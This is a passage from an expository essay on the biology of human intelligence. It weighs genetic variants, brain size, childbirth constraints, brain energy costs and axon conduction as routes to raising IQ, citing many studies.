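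The effect on test scores is small so far. If one SD of the genetic score is worth about five IQ points, as assumed earlier, the Icelandic decline comes to 0.05 points per decade, or a few times that if the variants missing from the score are declining too. The Flynn effect raised test scores by about three points per decade over much of the same period. But the reversal matters for Algernon's law. If farming, schools or contraception can, within a few dozen generations, change whether a trait helps or hurts reproduction, the trait's present level is unlikely to be an optimum that selection settled on long ago.

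### What removing harmful mutations might gain

Algernon's law hardly applies to raising intelligence by reducing mutation load, because repairing a damaged gene restores a version that selection already favours. In *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance*, Malawsky, Koko and colleagues measured the effect of such damage in British children who took IQ tests at ages 4, 8 and 16. For each child, they added up the rare variants that disable or alter a protein, giving more weight to genes in which selection removes such variants quickly. Children with a heavier burden had lower IQs on average. Variants that disable a gene had about three times the effect of those that alter its protein, and rare variants that leave the protein unchanged had no detectable effect, as expected if the damage itself lowers IQ.

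The effect shrank as the children grew up. In adults, Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding parts of genes account for only 1 percent of the variance in cognitive performance, compared with 20 percent for common variants. That sounds like a poor target, but variance measures how much people differ in their load, and everyone could have a substantial load while differing little in it. One percent of the variance corresponds to an SD of 1.5 IQ points. If people carry *n* harmful variants on average, all of equal effect and scattered at random, then removing all of them would raise the average by:

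1.5 × √*n* IQ points

This comes to about 2 points with two variants per person, and about 7 with 20. The real variants differ greatly in effect, and nobody knows the right number to use. The few people who carry a single variant with a large effect would gain far more than the average. The rare variants also had more influence among the lowest-scoring children, so removing them would probably do more to prevent low scores than to produce exceptional ones. Harmful variants in the rest of the genome would add to these figures, as would those that everyone now carries, which studies of differences between people can't detect.

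### Genetic links with autism, schizophrenia and short sight

Changing common variants carries a different risk, which is that a variant that raises intelligence can also affect other traits (pleiotropy). Geneticists measure the overall tendency with a genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and is positive if the variants that raise one trait tend to raise the other. In a study of intelligence in 269,867 people, Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of roughly +0.2 with autism and −0.2 with schizophrenia. Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Phenotypic and genotypic correlation between myopia and intelligence*, used data from British twins to estimate a correlation of about +0.14 with short sight.

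All three correlations are weak, and the one with schizophrenia is favorable. Suppose someone raised the genetic part of intelligence by one SD, which is 10 or 11 IQ points if heritability is one half. Suppose also that autism affects 2 percent of people, schizophrenia affects 1 percent, and both have a heritability of about 80 percent, a typical figure from twin studies. If each condition appears when a person's total risk passes a threshold, autism would rise to about 3 percent and schizophrenia would fall to about 0.6 percent. Short sight, which glasses can usually correct, would become slightly more common. These estimates assume that the added variants are a typical sample of those that affect intelligence, and that the correlations hold outside the normal range.

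The positive genetic correlation between autism and intelligence comes from common variants. Many autistic people nevertheless have an intellectual disability, largely because rare damaging variants both raise the risk of autism and lower IQ. Removing these rare variants should therefore reduce the risk of autism and raise IQ.

Two traits can also share many variants even when the correlation between them is weak. The studies of bipolar disorder and autism that counted the variants behind intelligence both found some variants that raise intelligence and the risk of the condition together, and others that raise one and lower the other. This makes the side effects of any particular set of variants harder to predict. It also means that someone choosing variants could favour those that raise intelligence without raising the risk of autism, if researchers could estimate each effect accurately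 enough.

### Is mental illness the price of the human brain?

According to a bolder theory, serious mental illness is a by-product of what made humans intelligent. Schizophrenia affects about 1 percent of people nearly everywhere. It is highly heritable, and people with it have fewer children, so selection should have removed the genes responsible. The psychiatrists Timothy Crow and Jonathan Burns proposed that these genes persist because they also gave us language and social intelligence.

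Sikela and Searles Quick (2018), in *Genomic trade-offs*, name a candidate called Olduvai, a short stretch of DNA that codes for part of a protein and repeats many times in the genome. Humans have about 300 copies, compared with 90 to 130 in great apes, 30 to 60 in monkeys and fewer than 10 in other mammals. Most of the human copies lie in one region of chromosome 1. People who have an extra copy of a section of this region tend to have large heads and are more likely to be autistic, while people who lack the section tend to have small heads and are more likely to have schizophrenia. Some small studies have linked more copies of particular types of Olduvai to higher test scores or to more severe autism symptoms. Repeated sequences are prone to copying errors, so on this theory the process that added useful copies also keeps producing harmful rearrangements.

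The evidence for this theory is thin. The region also contains about 40 genes without Olduvai sequences, and a large duplication or deletion can change the number of those genes too. Duplications and deletions each occur in both conditions. Olduvai copy number rises with brain size across primates, but so do many other things, and a sequence that helped our ancestors' brains grow need not be a major cause of illness today.

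Schizophrenia doesn't need a hidden benefit to persist either. The trend in the schizophrenia score disappeared only after Akbari and colleagues removed 825 places in the genome from their analysis. When risk is spread so widely, selection against each variant is weak, and mutation keeps supplying new ones. Griffin and colleagues argue that the more common forms of autism and ADHD must once have been useful because they are heritable and widespread. They may have been useful, but the same objection applies, so their being common doesn't show it.

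The trend is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Over 10,000 years, the schizophrenia score fell by 0.74 SD while the intelligence score rose by the same amount, which fits the negative correlation between them in living people. If the variants behind schizophrenia also raised intelligence, the two scores should have risen together.

Families provide another test. If the variants that cause schizophrenia benefit people who carry some of them without becoming ill, patients' healthy brothers and sisters should have more children than average. Power and colleagues (2013) checked this in Swedish records covering 2.3 million people. Patients' sisters had 2 or 3 percent more children than other women, far too few to make up for the children that patients did not have, and their brothers had fewer than other men. The variants could still have had an advantage in the Stone Age that has since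 disappeared. But on present evidence, people with fewer of the common variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia would tend to be slightly more intelligent.

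## Does a larger brain make a person more intelligent?

The human brain more than doubled in volume over two million years, so enlarging it further would be an obvious way to try to make people more intelligent. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* describes how researchers in Europe and Russia began collecting the brains of dead scientists and artists in the 1830s, but learned little about talent from them. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) gave later researchers a better method because it measures the brains of living people, who can also take IQ tests.

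### Brain volume and IQ

People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests on average. The correlation between brain volume and IQ would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if they always rose together. The first MRI study, in 1991, tested 40 college students and reported a correlation of 0.51. In 2005 the psychologist Michael McDaniel combined 37 samples totaling 1,530 people and found a correlation of 0.33. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined results from more than 26,000 people and estimated it at about 0.24. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, found 0.19 among 13,608 members of UK Biobank.

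The estimates fell mainly because the early studies were small. With 40 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. If researchers mostly publish significant results, most published studies of that size will report 0.31 or more, even when the true figure is 0.2. Nave and colleagues cite an earlier review in which published results averaged 0.30 and unpublished ones only 0.17. Larger studies can detect a weak correlation without overestimating it, so their results can be significant and get published even when they are close to the true figure.

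Differences in method explain some of the rest. In some samples, IQ varied less than it does in the general population, which makes a correlation look weaker than it is, and McDaniel adjusted for this. Pietschnig and colleagues get 0.29 for healthy people when they make the same adjustment. Nave's low figure partly reflects random error in UK Biobank's short reasoning test, and allowing for that error raises the figure from 0.19 to about 0.25. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four tests to measure general intelligence (g), and Deary and colleagues give its result as 0.28.

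Researchers still disagree somewhat about the correlation between brain size and IQ. The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates argued for 0.40, counting only healthy people who had taken thorough IQ tests. Pietschnig and colleagues applied the same criteria to more recent data and got 0.34. They also ran their analysis in 432 defensible ways and got results from 0.10 to 0.37, mostly in the 0.20s. About 0.25 seems a reasonable estimate, or perhaps 0.3 for g itself.

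If the whole correlation is causal, the effect of a larger brain is easy to calculate:

expected gain in IQ = correlation × 15 × increase in brain volume (in SD)

With a correlation of 0.24, a brain one standard deviation (SD) larger is associated with an IQ 3.6 points higher on average (0.24 × 15, the SD of IQ scores). Nave's figures imply that one SD of brain volume is a little over 100 cubic centimetres, or about 8 percent of an average brain.

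### Able people with small brains

A correlation of 0.24 leaves nearly all the variation in IQ unexplained. Among people with the same brain volume, IQ would still have an SD of 15 × √(1 − 0.24²), or 14.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. So there should be many very able people with small brains. If both traits follow bell curves, about one in 190 people whose brains are two SD smaller than average would score above 130, compared with one in 44 of the whole population. The brain of Anatole France, a French novelist who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, weighed only about 1,000 grams after his death, although it had probably shrunk by then because he was 80.

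Women's brains are smaller than men's on average. If this difference in size had the same effect as size differences within each sex, men would score about 5 IQ points higher. But Deary and colleagues report that the sexes differ very little or not at all in average intelligence. They suggest that other features of the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in size. Nave and colleagues mention that women tend to have a thicker cortex, which could be one such feature.

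### Is size the cause?

Differences between families could explain the correlation even if brain size had no effect on intelligence. Wealthier parents, for example, might feed their children better, which helps the brain grow, and send them to better schools, which raises their scores. Siblings grow up in the same home, so comparing them removes most of these differences. Researchers can then test whether the sibling with the larger brain also tends to have the higher IQ.

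The first studies suggested that a larger brain does not make a person more intelligent. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* (Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues, 2000) compared 36 pairs of siblings and found a correlation of essentially zero. But with so few pairs, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.2 in either direction, so the study could have missed a real effect. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used a sample of 1,022 people and found a correlation of 0.18 within families. In a second sample of 2,698 people, the correlation between head circumference and intelligence was 0.19. Both figures are adjusted for measurement error. They are somewhat lower than the best estimates for the general population, so family background may explain part of the link, but most of the link remains within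 families. At a correlation of 0.18, a brain one standard deviation larger would add 2.7 IQ points.

Siblings can still differ in other ways, for example if one was ill as a baby. Mental activity might also make the brain grow. Genetic data help because people receive their genes before either can happen. If larger brains raise intelligence, a genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ, but a variant that raises IQ need not enlarge the brain, since it could work in some other way, such as by adjusting synapses. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, describe a study that found this pattern. At all 24 places in the genome with the clearest links to brain volume, the variant that went with a larger brain also went with a higher IQ. The same was true at only 62 percent of the 243 places with the clearest links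 to IQ, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

*Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length, associates with intelligence* reports that genetic variants linked to infants' head size were associated with better test scores later, while variants linked to birth weight or length were not. This suggests that intelligence is related to early growth of the brain rather than of the whole body.

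The link is probably causal, but volume itself may not be what matters. Lee and Morris note that the agreement between the two sets of genetic effects weakened when larger studies added more places in the genome. They suggest that volume may stand in for the number of neurons in certain regions. In line with this, Nave and colleagues found that grey matter accounted for most of the link with test scores, and white matter and fluid for much less. If Lee and Morris are right, a treatment that enlarged the brain without adding neurons might not raise intelligence.

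### Why elephants are not more intelligent than people

Comparisons between species also suggest that volume is a poor measure. A cow's brain is over 100 times as large as a mouse's, but Scientific American reports that cows are no smarter. A large body needs a large brain for routine work, such as handling signals from more skin and controlling more muscle. Biologists therefore tried to subtract this work by comparing an animal's brain with the size they would expect for its body:

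expected brain mass = constant × (body mass)^¾

An animal's expected brain mass is proportional to its body mass raised to the power of ¾. A muskrat weighs 16 times as much as a mouse, and its brain is 16^¾, or 8, times as heavy, as expected. The encephalisation quotient is an animal's actual brain mass divided by its expected brain mass. It is 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins, up to 4.8 for monkeys and 0.5 for oxen.

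The encephalization quotient ranks capuchin monkeys well above chimpanzees and gorillas, although the apes do better on most reasoning tasks. It also falls as body weight rises, even if the brain stays the same. A person whose weight doubled would drop from 7.5 to about 4.5, below a dolphin, without becoming any less intelligent.

The number of neurons in the cortex predicts intelligence better than brain size does, and it depends on how densely the neurons are packed. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons with more space between them. When brain mass doubles from one rodent species to another, the number of neurons rises by only about 60 percent. Among monkeys, the owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of the marmoset's and twice as many neurons. After ten doublings in mass, a brain that followed the rodent pattern would have about 110 times as many neurons as at the start,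 and one that followed the primate pattern about 1,000 times as many. According to an estimate in Scientific American, a rodent with 100 billion neurons, a little above the usual figure for humans, would need a brain weighing 45 kg.

The African elephant supports the case for counting neurons in the cortex. Its brain weighs about three times as much as ours. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in one elephant's brain, also about three times the human number. But nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, and the cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the usual human figure.

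Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice as many as a human. Either pilot whales are far more intelligent than people have recognized, which is hard to test in an animal that lives at sea and has no hands, or the number of cortical neurons does not determine intelligence by itself. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that intelligence across species follows both the number of cortical neurons and how fast they work. Whales have large, widely spaced neurons, so their signals have further to travel.

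### Larger neurons and shorter paths

Differences in individual neurons may matter for intelligence among people too. Surgeons sometimes have to remove healthy cortex to reach diseased tissue deeper in the brain. Goriounova and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, kept such tissue alive and studied its pyramidal neurons, the main cells that carry signals between parts of the cortex. They compared the cells with the patients' IQ test scores.

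In one study, patients with higher IQs had neurons with longer and more complex dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. The electrical pulses in their neurons also stayed faster during repeated firing than those in lower-scoring patients. In a computer model, larger dendrites made the start of each pulse faster, which let the neuron follow rapid changes in its inputs more precisely. This is a plausible way that larger dendrites could raise intelligence, but the study covered only a few dozen patients, all with a brain disorder, and one region of the cortex. It also can't show whether larger dendrites make people more intelligent or a lifetime of learning makes dendrites grow.

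These results complicate the idea that brain volume matters because it reflects the number of neurons. Larger dendrites take up more space, so a person could have a larger cortex because the cells are bigger rather than more numerous. The postmortem counts also show that volume is an unreliable guide to the number of neurons, since a light brain could have more than heavier ones.

How the brain's connections are organised may also matter. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many intermediate areas a signal passes through between one part of the brain and another, and found that people with shorter paths tended to have higher IQs. The same year Edward Bullmore's group recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 29 people and found that those with the most direct and fastest communication had the best working memory. Long direct connections use space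 and energy, so a brain can't have them everywhere. Both findings deserve some caution, because brain volume also looked far more important in the first small studies than it does now.

### How much could size alone add?

Only about one healthy person in 740 has a brain more than three SD larger than average. If someone with an average-sized brain had one three SD larger, their expected IQ would be about 8 points higher based on the sibling figure, or 11 points higher based on the correlation of 0.24. Someone whose brain was already large would gain less before its size exceeded the range that researchers have studied.

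With a correlation of 0.24, a gain of 15 IQ points would take a 4.2 SD increase in brain volume, or about 440 cubic centimetres, which would make an average brain a third larger. The same gain would take about 590 cubic centimetres with the sibling correlation, and about 265 even with Gignac and Bates's 0.40.

The gains may also shrink as brains become very large. In Nave's data, the link between brain size and test scores seems to weaken or disappear at the extremes, though few people have brains that large or small. The University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs* points out that people with megalencephaly, an abnormal enlargement of the brain, typically have below-average IQs. This is weak evidence about healthy enlargement, because the disorders that cause megalencephaly can disrupt brain development in other ways.

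A better reason to expect smaller gains is that neurons in larger brains are less well connected. In *Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex*, Karbowski shows that across mammals, the number of synapses per neuron grows only as grey matter volume to the power of 0.1, while the chance that any two neurons are directly connected falls as volume to the power of 0.8. If a human cortex grew by a third and followed this pattern, each neuron would have about 3 percent more synapses, but the chance that any two were directly connected would fall by about 20 percent. Signals would also take longer to cross the brain.

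At 3.6 points per SD, the 750 cubic centimetres that brains have gained since the early members of our genus would add only about 25 IQ points. IQ has no real meaning for a species that nobody can test, but the gap between their abilities and ours was presumably much wider than that between IQs of 75 and 100. The brain's organisation probably also changed as it grew, so we should not expect enlarging a modern brain without reorganising it to produce gains as large as those from evolution.

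## Could a larger-brained child be born and fed?

Gaining 15 IQ points through brain size alone would take a brain about a third larger than average, if the correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ is entirely causal. A child with such a brain would have to fit through the mother's pelvis at birth, and the family would have to feed the child through years of growth. Both would have been serious obstacles for our ancestors, and they are common explanations of why human brains did not grow larger.

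### The obstetrical dilemma

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described a conflict he called the obstetrical dilemma. Our ancestors were walking upright at least four million years ago, and upright walking seemed to favour a narrow pelvis. When brains began to get larger about two million years later, babies needed a wider one. Washburn proposed that selection resolved this conflict by making birth earlier. Babies are born while their heads still fit through the pelvis, and most of their brain growth happens after birth.

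Human newborns seem less mature than newborn great apes. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023) puts the human brain at birth at no more than 30 percent of its adult size, compared with 40 to 65 percent in the great apes. The zoologist Adolf Portmann estimated that a human pregnancy would have to last 18 to 21 months to produce a baby as mature as a newborn chimpanzee.

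Birth is also dangerous. In obstructed labour the womb contracts but the baby can't get out, usually because its head or shoulders are too large for the mother's pelvis. This happens in 3 to 6 percent of births worldwide, according to *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues, 2016). *Reconsidering the developmental origins of adult disease paradigm* reports that obstructed labour accounts for about one in seven maternal deaths in Ethiopia.

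The pelvis may not have been the main limit on brain size. If it was, Caesarean sections already offer a way around it.

### Does pregnancy end when the mother runs short of energy?

Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) point out in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (altriciality is helplessness at birth) that human babies are not really born early. Human pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks, compared with 32 in chimpanzees and 37 or 38 in gorillas, and is 37 days longer than expected for a primate of our body weight. A newborn human's brain is 47 percent larger than a newborn gorilla's, and it is a small fraction of its adult size only because the adult brain is so large.

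Dunsworth and colleagues think that the mother's energy supply sets the length of pregnancy. Most people can't spend more than about 2 to 2.5 times their basal metabolic rate, the energy a body uses at complete rest, for long, though Tour de France cyclists can spend four or five times that rate. Pregnant women reach twice their basal rate by the sixth month and stay there, even where they do heavy manual work. The fetus needs more energy every week. By nine months its demands are about to push the mother past 2.1 times her basal rate, and on this theory that is when labour begins. After birth the baby grows more slowly, so the mother can still meet its needs with milk.

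A limit like this would be harder to remove than a narrow pelvis, because the mother might not be able to grow a baby with a larger head even if a surgeon could deliver it. Well-fed women also seem to stay below the limit, which suggests that it depends on how fast the body can process energy rather than on how much food is available.

But the evidence for the ceiling is thin. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, object that the figure of 2.1 comes from one small study. A theory about what starts labour also doesn't explain why the pelvis is as wide as it is, and *Humans as inverted bats* argues that the two kinds of explanation are compatible. Grunstra and colleagues, who defend the obstetrical dilemma, accept that human pregnancy is not cut short. So Washburn was probably wrong about early birth, but there could still be conflicting pressures on the width of the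 pelvis.

### Why is the pelvis not wider?

Dunsworth and colleagues calculated how much wider the pelvis would have to be for a human baby to be born with 40 percent of its adult brain size, as chimpanzees are. The baby's brain would measure about 640 cubic centimetres instead of the usual 350 to 400, and the opening at the top of the birth canal would need to be up to 3 centimetres wider. Some women already have a pelvis that wide.

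The usual explanation for why more women don't have wider hips is that they would make walking less efficient. When a walker is on one leg, the body's weight tips the pelvis towards the raised leg, and muscles on the outside of the hip hold it level. In the standard model, the weight acts on a longer lever when the hips are wider, so these muscles work harder and use more energy.

Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015), in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, tested whether people with wider hips use more energy to walk and run. They scanned the hips of 26 men and women and measured how much oxygen they used on a treadmill. Hip width explained less than 2 percent of the differences in energy used for walking and even less for running. The hip muscles that might have to work harder with a wider pelvis account for only about 6 percent of the energy used in walking and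 10 percent in running, so even a large increase in their work would barely change the total.

Grunstra and colleagues reply that a study of this size can easily miss a weak effect, especially as everyone in it was a fit recreational runner aged 20 to 35. A reanalysis of the same data found that women with wider hips used slightly more energy. Grunstra and colleagues also argue that after four million years of upright walking, selection should have removed the pelvises that made walking very difficult, so a study of living people would find little. Computer simulations, however, can test pelvises that no living person has. In *Testing the limits*, widening the simulated hips by 20 to 40 percent raised the energy used in walking by no more than the normal variation between people. Saving energy therefore looks like a weak reason for a narrow pelvis.

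The pelvic floor is a better explanation for why the birth canal is not wider. This sheet of muscle and connective tissue closes the bottom of the pelvis and, in an animal that stands upright, holds up the organs above it. A wider canal leaves a larger gap for it to span, which raises the risk of incontinence and of prolapse, in which organs sink out of place. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis*, a large study of UK Biobank members, found disadvantages to both narrow and wide canals. People with narrower canals had fewer pelvic floor disorders but more obstructed labour and emergency Caesareans. Those with wider canals walked more slowly and had more arthritis of the hip.

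Fossil evidence supports the same conclusion. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* reports that the parts of the pelvis important for childbirth are very similar in Neanderthal and modern women, while those important for walking differ. If the needs of walking had determined the width of the birth canal, we might expect both to differ. However, Grunstra and colleagues call the size of the pelvis only a minor risk factor for pelvic floor disorders. A narrower canal must therefore have given our ancestors only a small advantage, which seems too little to outweigh the many deaths in childbirth.

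### The cliff-edge model

Mitteroecker and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of how such small advantages could keep birth dangerous. Let *D* be the size of the baby minus the size of the mother's birth canal. Larger babies are more likely to survive, and a narrower canal may protect the pelvic floor, so reproductive success rises slowly as *D* approaches zero. Once *D* is above zero, the baby doesn't fit, and without surgery reproductive success drops to zero.

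The best *D* for any one birth is just short of the point where the baby no longer fits through the birth canal. But *D* varies between births along a bell curve, because it depends on both parents' genes, the mother's diet and the length of the pregnancy. Selection can shift the whole curve but can't easily make it narrower. Shifting it away from that point saves the babies who would not have fit, but it makes all the others a little smaller, or the canals a little wider, than would be best.

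Suppose success is 1 at the edge and falls by 0.1 for each SD further back. The average number of surviving children is then highest when the middle of the curve is 1.7 SD back from the edge, which leaves 4.5 percent of births beyond it. That share rises to 11.1 percent if the model includes men, who share the genes for large heads and narrow pelvises but don't give birth. So even a weak advantage to being near the edge can explain a high rate of obstructed labour.

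Caesareans remove the cliff but leave the slope, so the model predicts that *D* will slowly increase:

change per generation = heritability × strength of selection

Mitteroecker and colleagues assume a heritability of 0.5 and a selection strength of about 0.08, which gives a change of 0.04 SD per generation. Caesareans have been safe and routine in rich countries for about two generations. If 3 percent of babies were too large for the birth canal before then, about 3.6 percent would be now, an increase of a fifth. Including men in the calculation reduces the increase to 9 percent. Mitteroecker and colleagues consider these figures accurate only to an order of magnitude.

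The obstetrician Grossman, in *Are human heads getting larger?*, objected that the modellers had no evidence that newborns' heads had grown. Doctors also perform more Caesareans for other reasons, such as obesity in mothers, fear of lawsuits and the loss of skill with forceps. In practice, there is also no sharp cutoff between heads that fit and heads that don't, since a woman who has more time to push is more likely to deliver the baby, though with a greater risk of injuring it. The lack of a cutoff weakens the model's exact figures more than its logic, which needs only a steep drop in successful births as heads get larger.

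A recent test gives the model less support than it seems to. KLI's *Over the edge* (2026), an announcement by the Austrian research institute where two of the model's authors work, describes a comparison of Swiss births from 1896 to 1939 with French births from 2011 to 2013. Watson and colleagues found that the share of births at risk of a mismatch rose from 0.05 percent to 14.6 percent. On a bell curve with a constant spread, that rise requires a shift of about 2.2 SD. The model predicts a shift of only about 0.16 SD over the four generations between the two sets of records. Something else must have caused nearly all of the change, possibly richer diets, which produce larger babies, or differences between the two populations.

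### Tighter births in other primates

A head that looks too large for the pelvis can still get through it. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, compared the pelvises of 130 females from 29 primate species with the heads of newborns. They used each species' usual birth position, which is face first for most monkeys and apes. Humans had the tightest fit of any ape, but several monkeys and bushbabies had a tighter one.

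The head of a newborn squirrel monkey has 1.92 times the area of the opening it must pass through. During labour the mother's ligaments relax and her hip bones temporarily separate, which doubles the area of the opening and lowers the ratio to 0.96. Birth is still dangerous, and in one captive colony 16 percent of the infants were stillborn. Japanese macaques also have large-headed young, but researchers who followed 281 macaque births over 27 years found no deaths of mothers or infants that they could link to the birth.

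It is less clear whether chimpanzee births are tight. An earlier study found that they are about as tight as ours, but it measured low in the birth canal, near the tip of the sacrum, the bone at the back of the pelvis. In women, this bone tilts during labour and adds 1 or 2 centimetres of space. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues therefore measured higher up, where the bones form a rigid ring, and found that chimpanzees have plenty of room there. Nobody knows how far a chimpanzee's sacrum tilts, so the lower part of the canal could still be tight.

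These comparisons make it less likely that the pelvis set an absolute limit on human brain size. Other primates with tight births have evolved looser joints and different birth positions, and humans might have evolved more such changes if larger brains had been useful enough.

### What a larger brain would cost to run

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that among primates the brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its volume. A brain 10 percent larger would therefore need about 41 more kilocalories a day, less than half an apple. Going by the correlations between brain size and IQ, the extra volume would add three to five IQ points. A brain a third larger would need about 140 more kilocalories a day. That could have mattered to a hunter-gatherer in a bad season, but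 it is trivial in a rich country.

A larger brain would raise energy needs proportionally more in children than in adults, because children's brains are larger relative to their bodies. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the brain uses 87 percent of the body's resting energy in newborns, 44 percent at age five and 20 to 25 percent in adults. The newborn figure is uncertain, since Scientific American gives 65 percent. In most mammals the share is 3 or 4 percent. Based on these figures, a brain 10 percent larger would raise resting energy needs by 2 to 2.5 percent in adults, 4.4 percent in five-year-olds and 6.5 to 8.7 percent in newborns.

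Children's growth seems to reflect the brain's energy needs. The anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues found that the brain's energy use peaks in childhood, at around the age when the body grows most slowly. They estimate that the brain's share of resting energy also peaks then, at about two-thirds, up from 50 to 60 percent at birth. These estimates conflict with the figures of 87 and 44 percent, and would mean that a 10 percent larger brain raises a young child's resting energy needs by about 6.5 percent. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, a paper on an extinct human relative with a small brain, cites their work as evidence that slow body growth frees energy for children's fast brain growth. The timing alone doesn't prove this, since slow growth could also have evolved to give children more years to learn. But a small body needs less food, so it would make sense to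 delay the body's growth until the brain needs less energy.

Someone also has to provide food until the child can find its own. The same paper describes an estimate by Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik that an ape mother without help can't raise young whose brains will exceed about 700 cubic centimetres in adulthood. Our brains are nearly twice that size, which on this view was possible only because fathers, grandparents and others helped.

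### Did the gut shrink to pay for the brain?

Our brains use a lot of energy, yet our bodies at rest use no more per kilogram than we would expect. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed an explanation called the expensive-tissue hypothesis. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* explains that they argued a better diet let our ancestors manage with a smaller one, which freed energy for the brain. If this trade-off were a fixed rule, people with much larger brains might have to give up part of another vital organ.

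The rule doesn't seem to hold in mammals. Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and found that, after adjusting for body size, neither the gut nor any other energy-intensive organ was smaller in species with larger brains. Those species did have less fat, as *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* notes. Fat takes little energy to maintain but is heavy to carry, and both fat and a clever brain can help an animal survive a famine, so an animal with one may need less of the other.

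The hypothesis has better support in fish. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that cichlid species with larger brains had smaller guts, and guppies bred for large brains also developed smaller guts. So brain and gut can compete for energy, but the mammal data suggest that they don't have to. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* describes the alternative that animals with larger brains simply took in more energy. People with enough food could also eat more to support a larger brain.

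### Which limits remain?

Where Caesareans are available, they have removed most of the danger that a large head once posed at birth. More than one in five births worldwide are now by Caesarean, and nearly one in three in the United States, according to *‘Everyone in my family has C-sections’*. A larger brain also widens the head by a smaller proportion, because width increases only with the cube root of volume. A newborn's head is about 9 centimetres across, so a brain 10 percent larger would widen it by about 3 millimetres, and a brain a third larger by about 9 millimetres. An extra 3 millimetres would make little difference to most births, but an extra 9 would probably make Caesareans far more common, because the risk of obstructed labour climbs steeply among the 5 to 10 percent of babies with the largest heads.

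Better food has made the adult brain's energy needs unimportant in rich countries, but it can make birth harder. A woman who was undernourished as a girl may have a small pelvis, and if she eats well during pregnancy, her baby may be too large for it. Where these women can't reach a surgeon, larger heads would cause more deaths.

The mother's energy ceiling, if it exists, is the one limit that neither surgery nor extra food would remove. It may not matter much if the brain is only moderately larger. At the adult rate of about 0.3 kilocalories per cubic centimetre a day, a newborn brain a third larger would use about 40 more kilocalories a day. That is small compared with the 2,800 that a woman with a basal rate of 1,400 would use each day in late pregnancy. But building the extra tissue would also take energy, and a fetus that reached the ceiling sooner might be born sooner. Premature birth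 raises the risk of learning difficulties, so this could cancel the benefit of a larger brain.

Most of the enlargement could instead happen after birth, when neither the pelvis nor the womb limits it. According to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*, the brain already grows by nearly 1,000 cubic centimetres after birth and reaches roughly adult volume at about six. For an adult brain to be a third larger, it would have to grow about 45 percent more after birth, either faster or for longer. Many families can now feed and protect a child for twenty years, so they could support a few more years of brain growth.

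It is less clear that this growth would raise intelligence. Nearly all the neurons in the cortex form before birth, and later growth mainly adds branches, connections, supporting cells and myelin. If brain size matters because larger brains have more neurons, extra growth in childhood would come too late to help much. A treatment would then have to produce the extra neurons in the womb, although they could start small and grow mostly after birth.

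## How fast and how small can neurons be?

With Caesareans and plentiful food, a child could probably be born and raised with a brain a third larger than average. But signals would have further to travel in such a brain, and the axons that carry them would take up more room. The alternative is to keep the brain the same size and fill it with more, smaller neurons. How far either approach could go depends on how fast an axon can carry signals and how thin it can be.

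### How a pulse travels along an axon

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 thousandths of a volt negative relative to the outside, and there is far more sodium outside than inside. When a patch of the membrane becomes less negative, its sodium channels open. Charged sodium atoms rush in and raise the voltage further. Some of this charge flows forward inside the axon and opens the channels in the next patch, which moves the pulse along.

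Pulses travel faster in a wider axon because the forward current gets further before it leaks out through the membrane. In a bare axon, one without myelin, the distance it reaches depends on two resistances, each measured for a given length of axon:

reach ∝ √(membrane resistance ÷ core resistance)

Doubling the width of a bare axon doubles the surface that current can leak through, so the membrane resistance halves. The cross-section of the core quadruples, so the core resistance falls to a quarter. The ratio of membrane resistance to core resistance therefore doubles, and the reach grows by its square root, √2, or about 41 percent. Each patch of membrane still takes the same time to charge, so the speed also rises by 41 percent, and the axon has to be four times as wide to be twice as fast.

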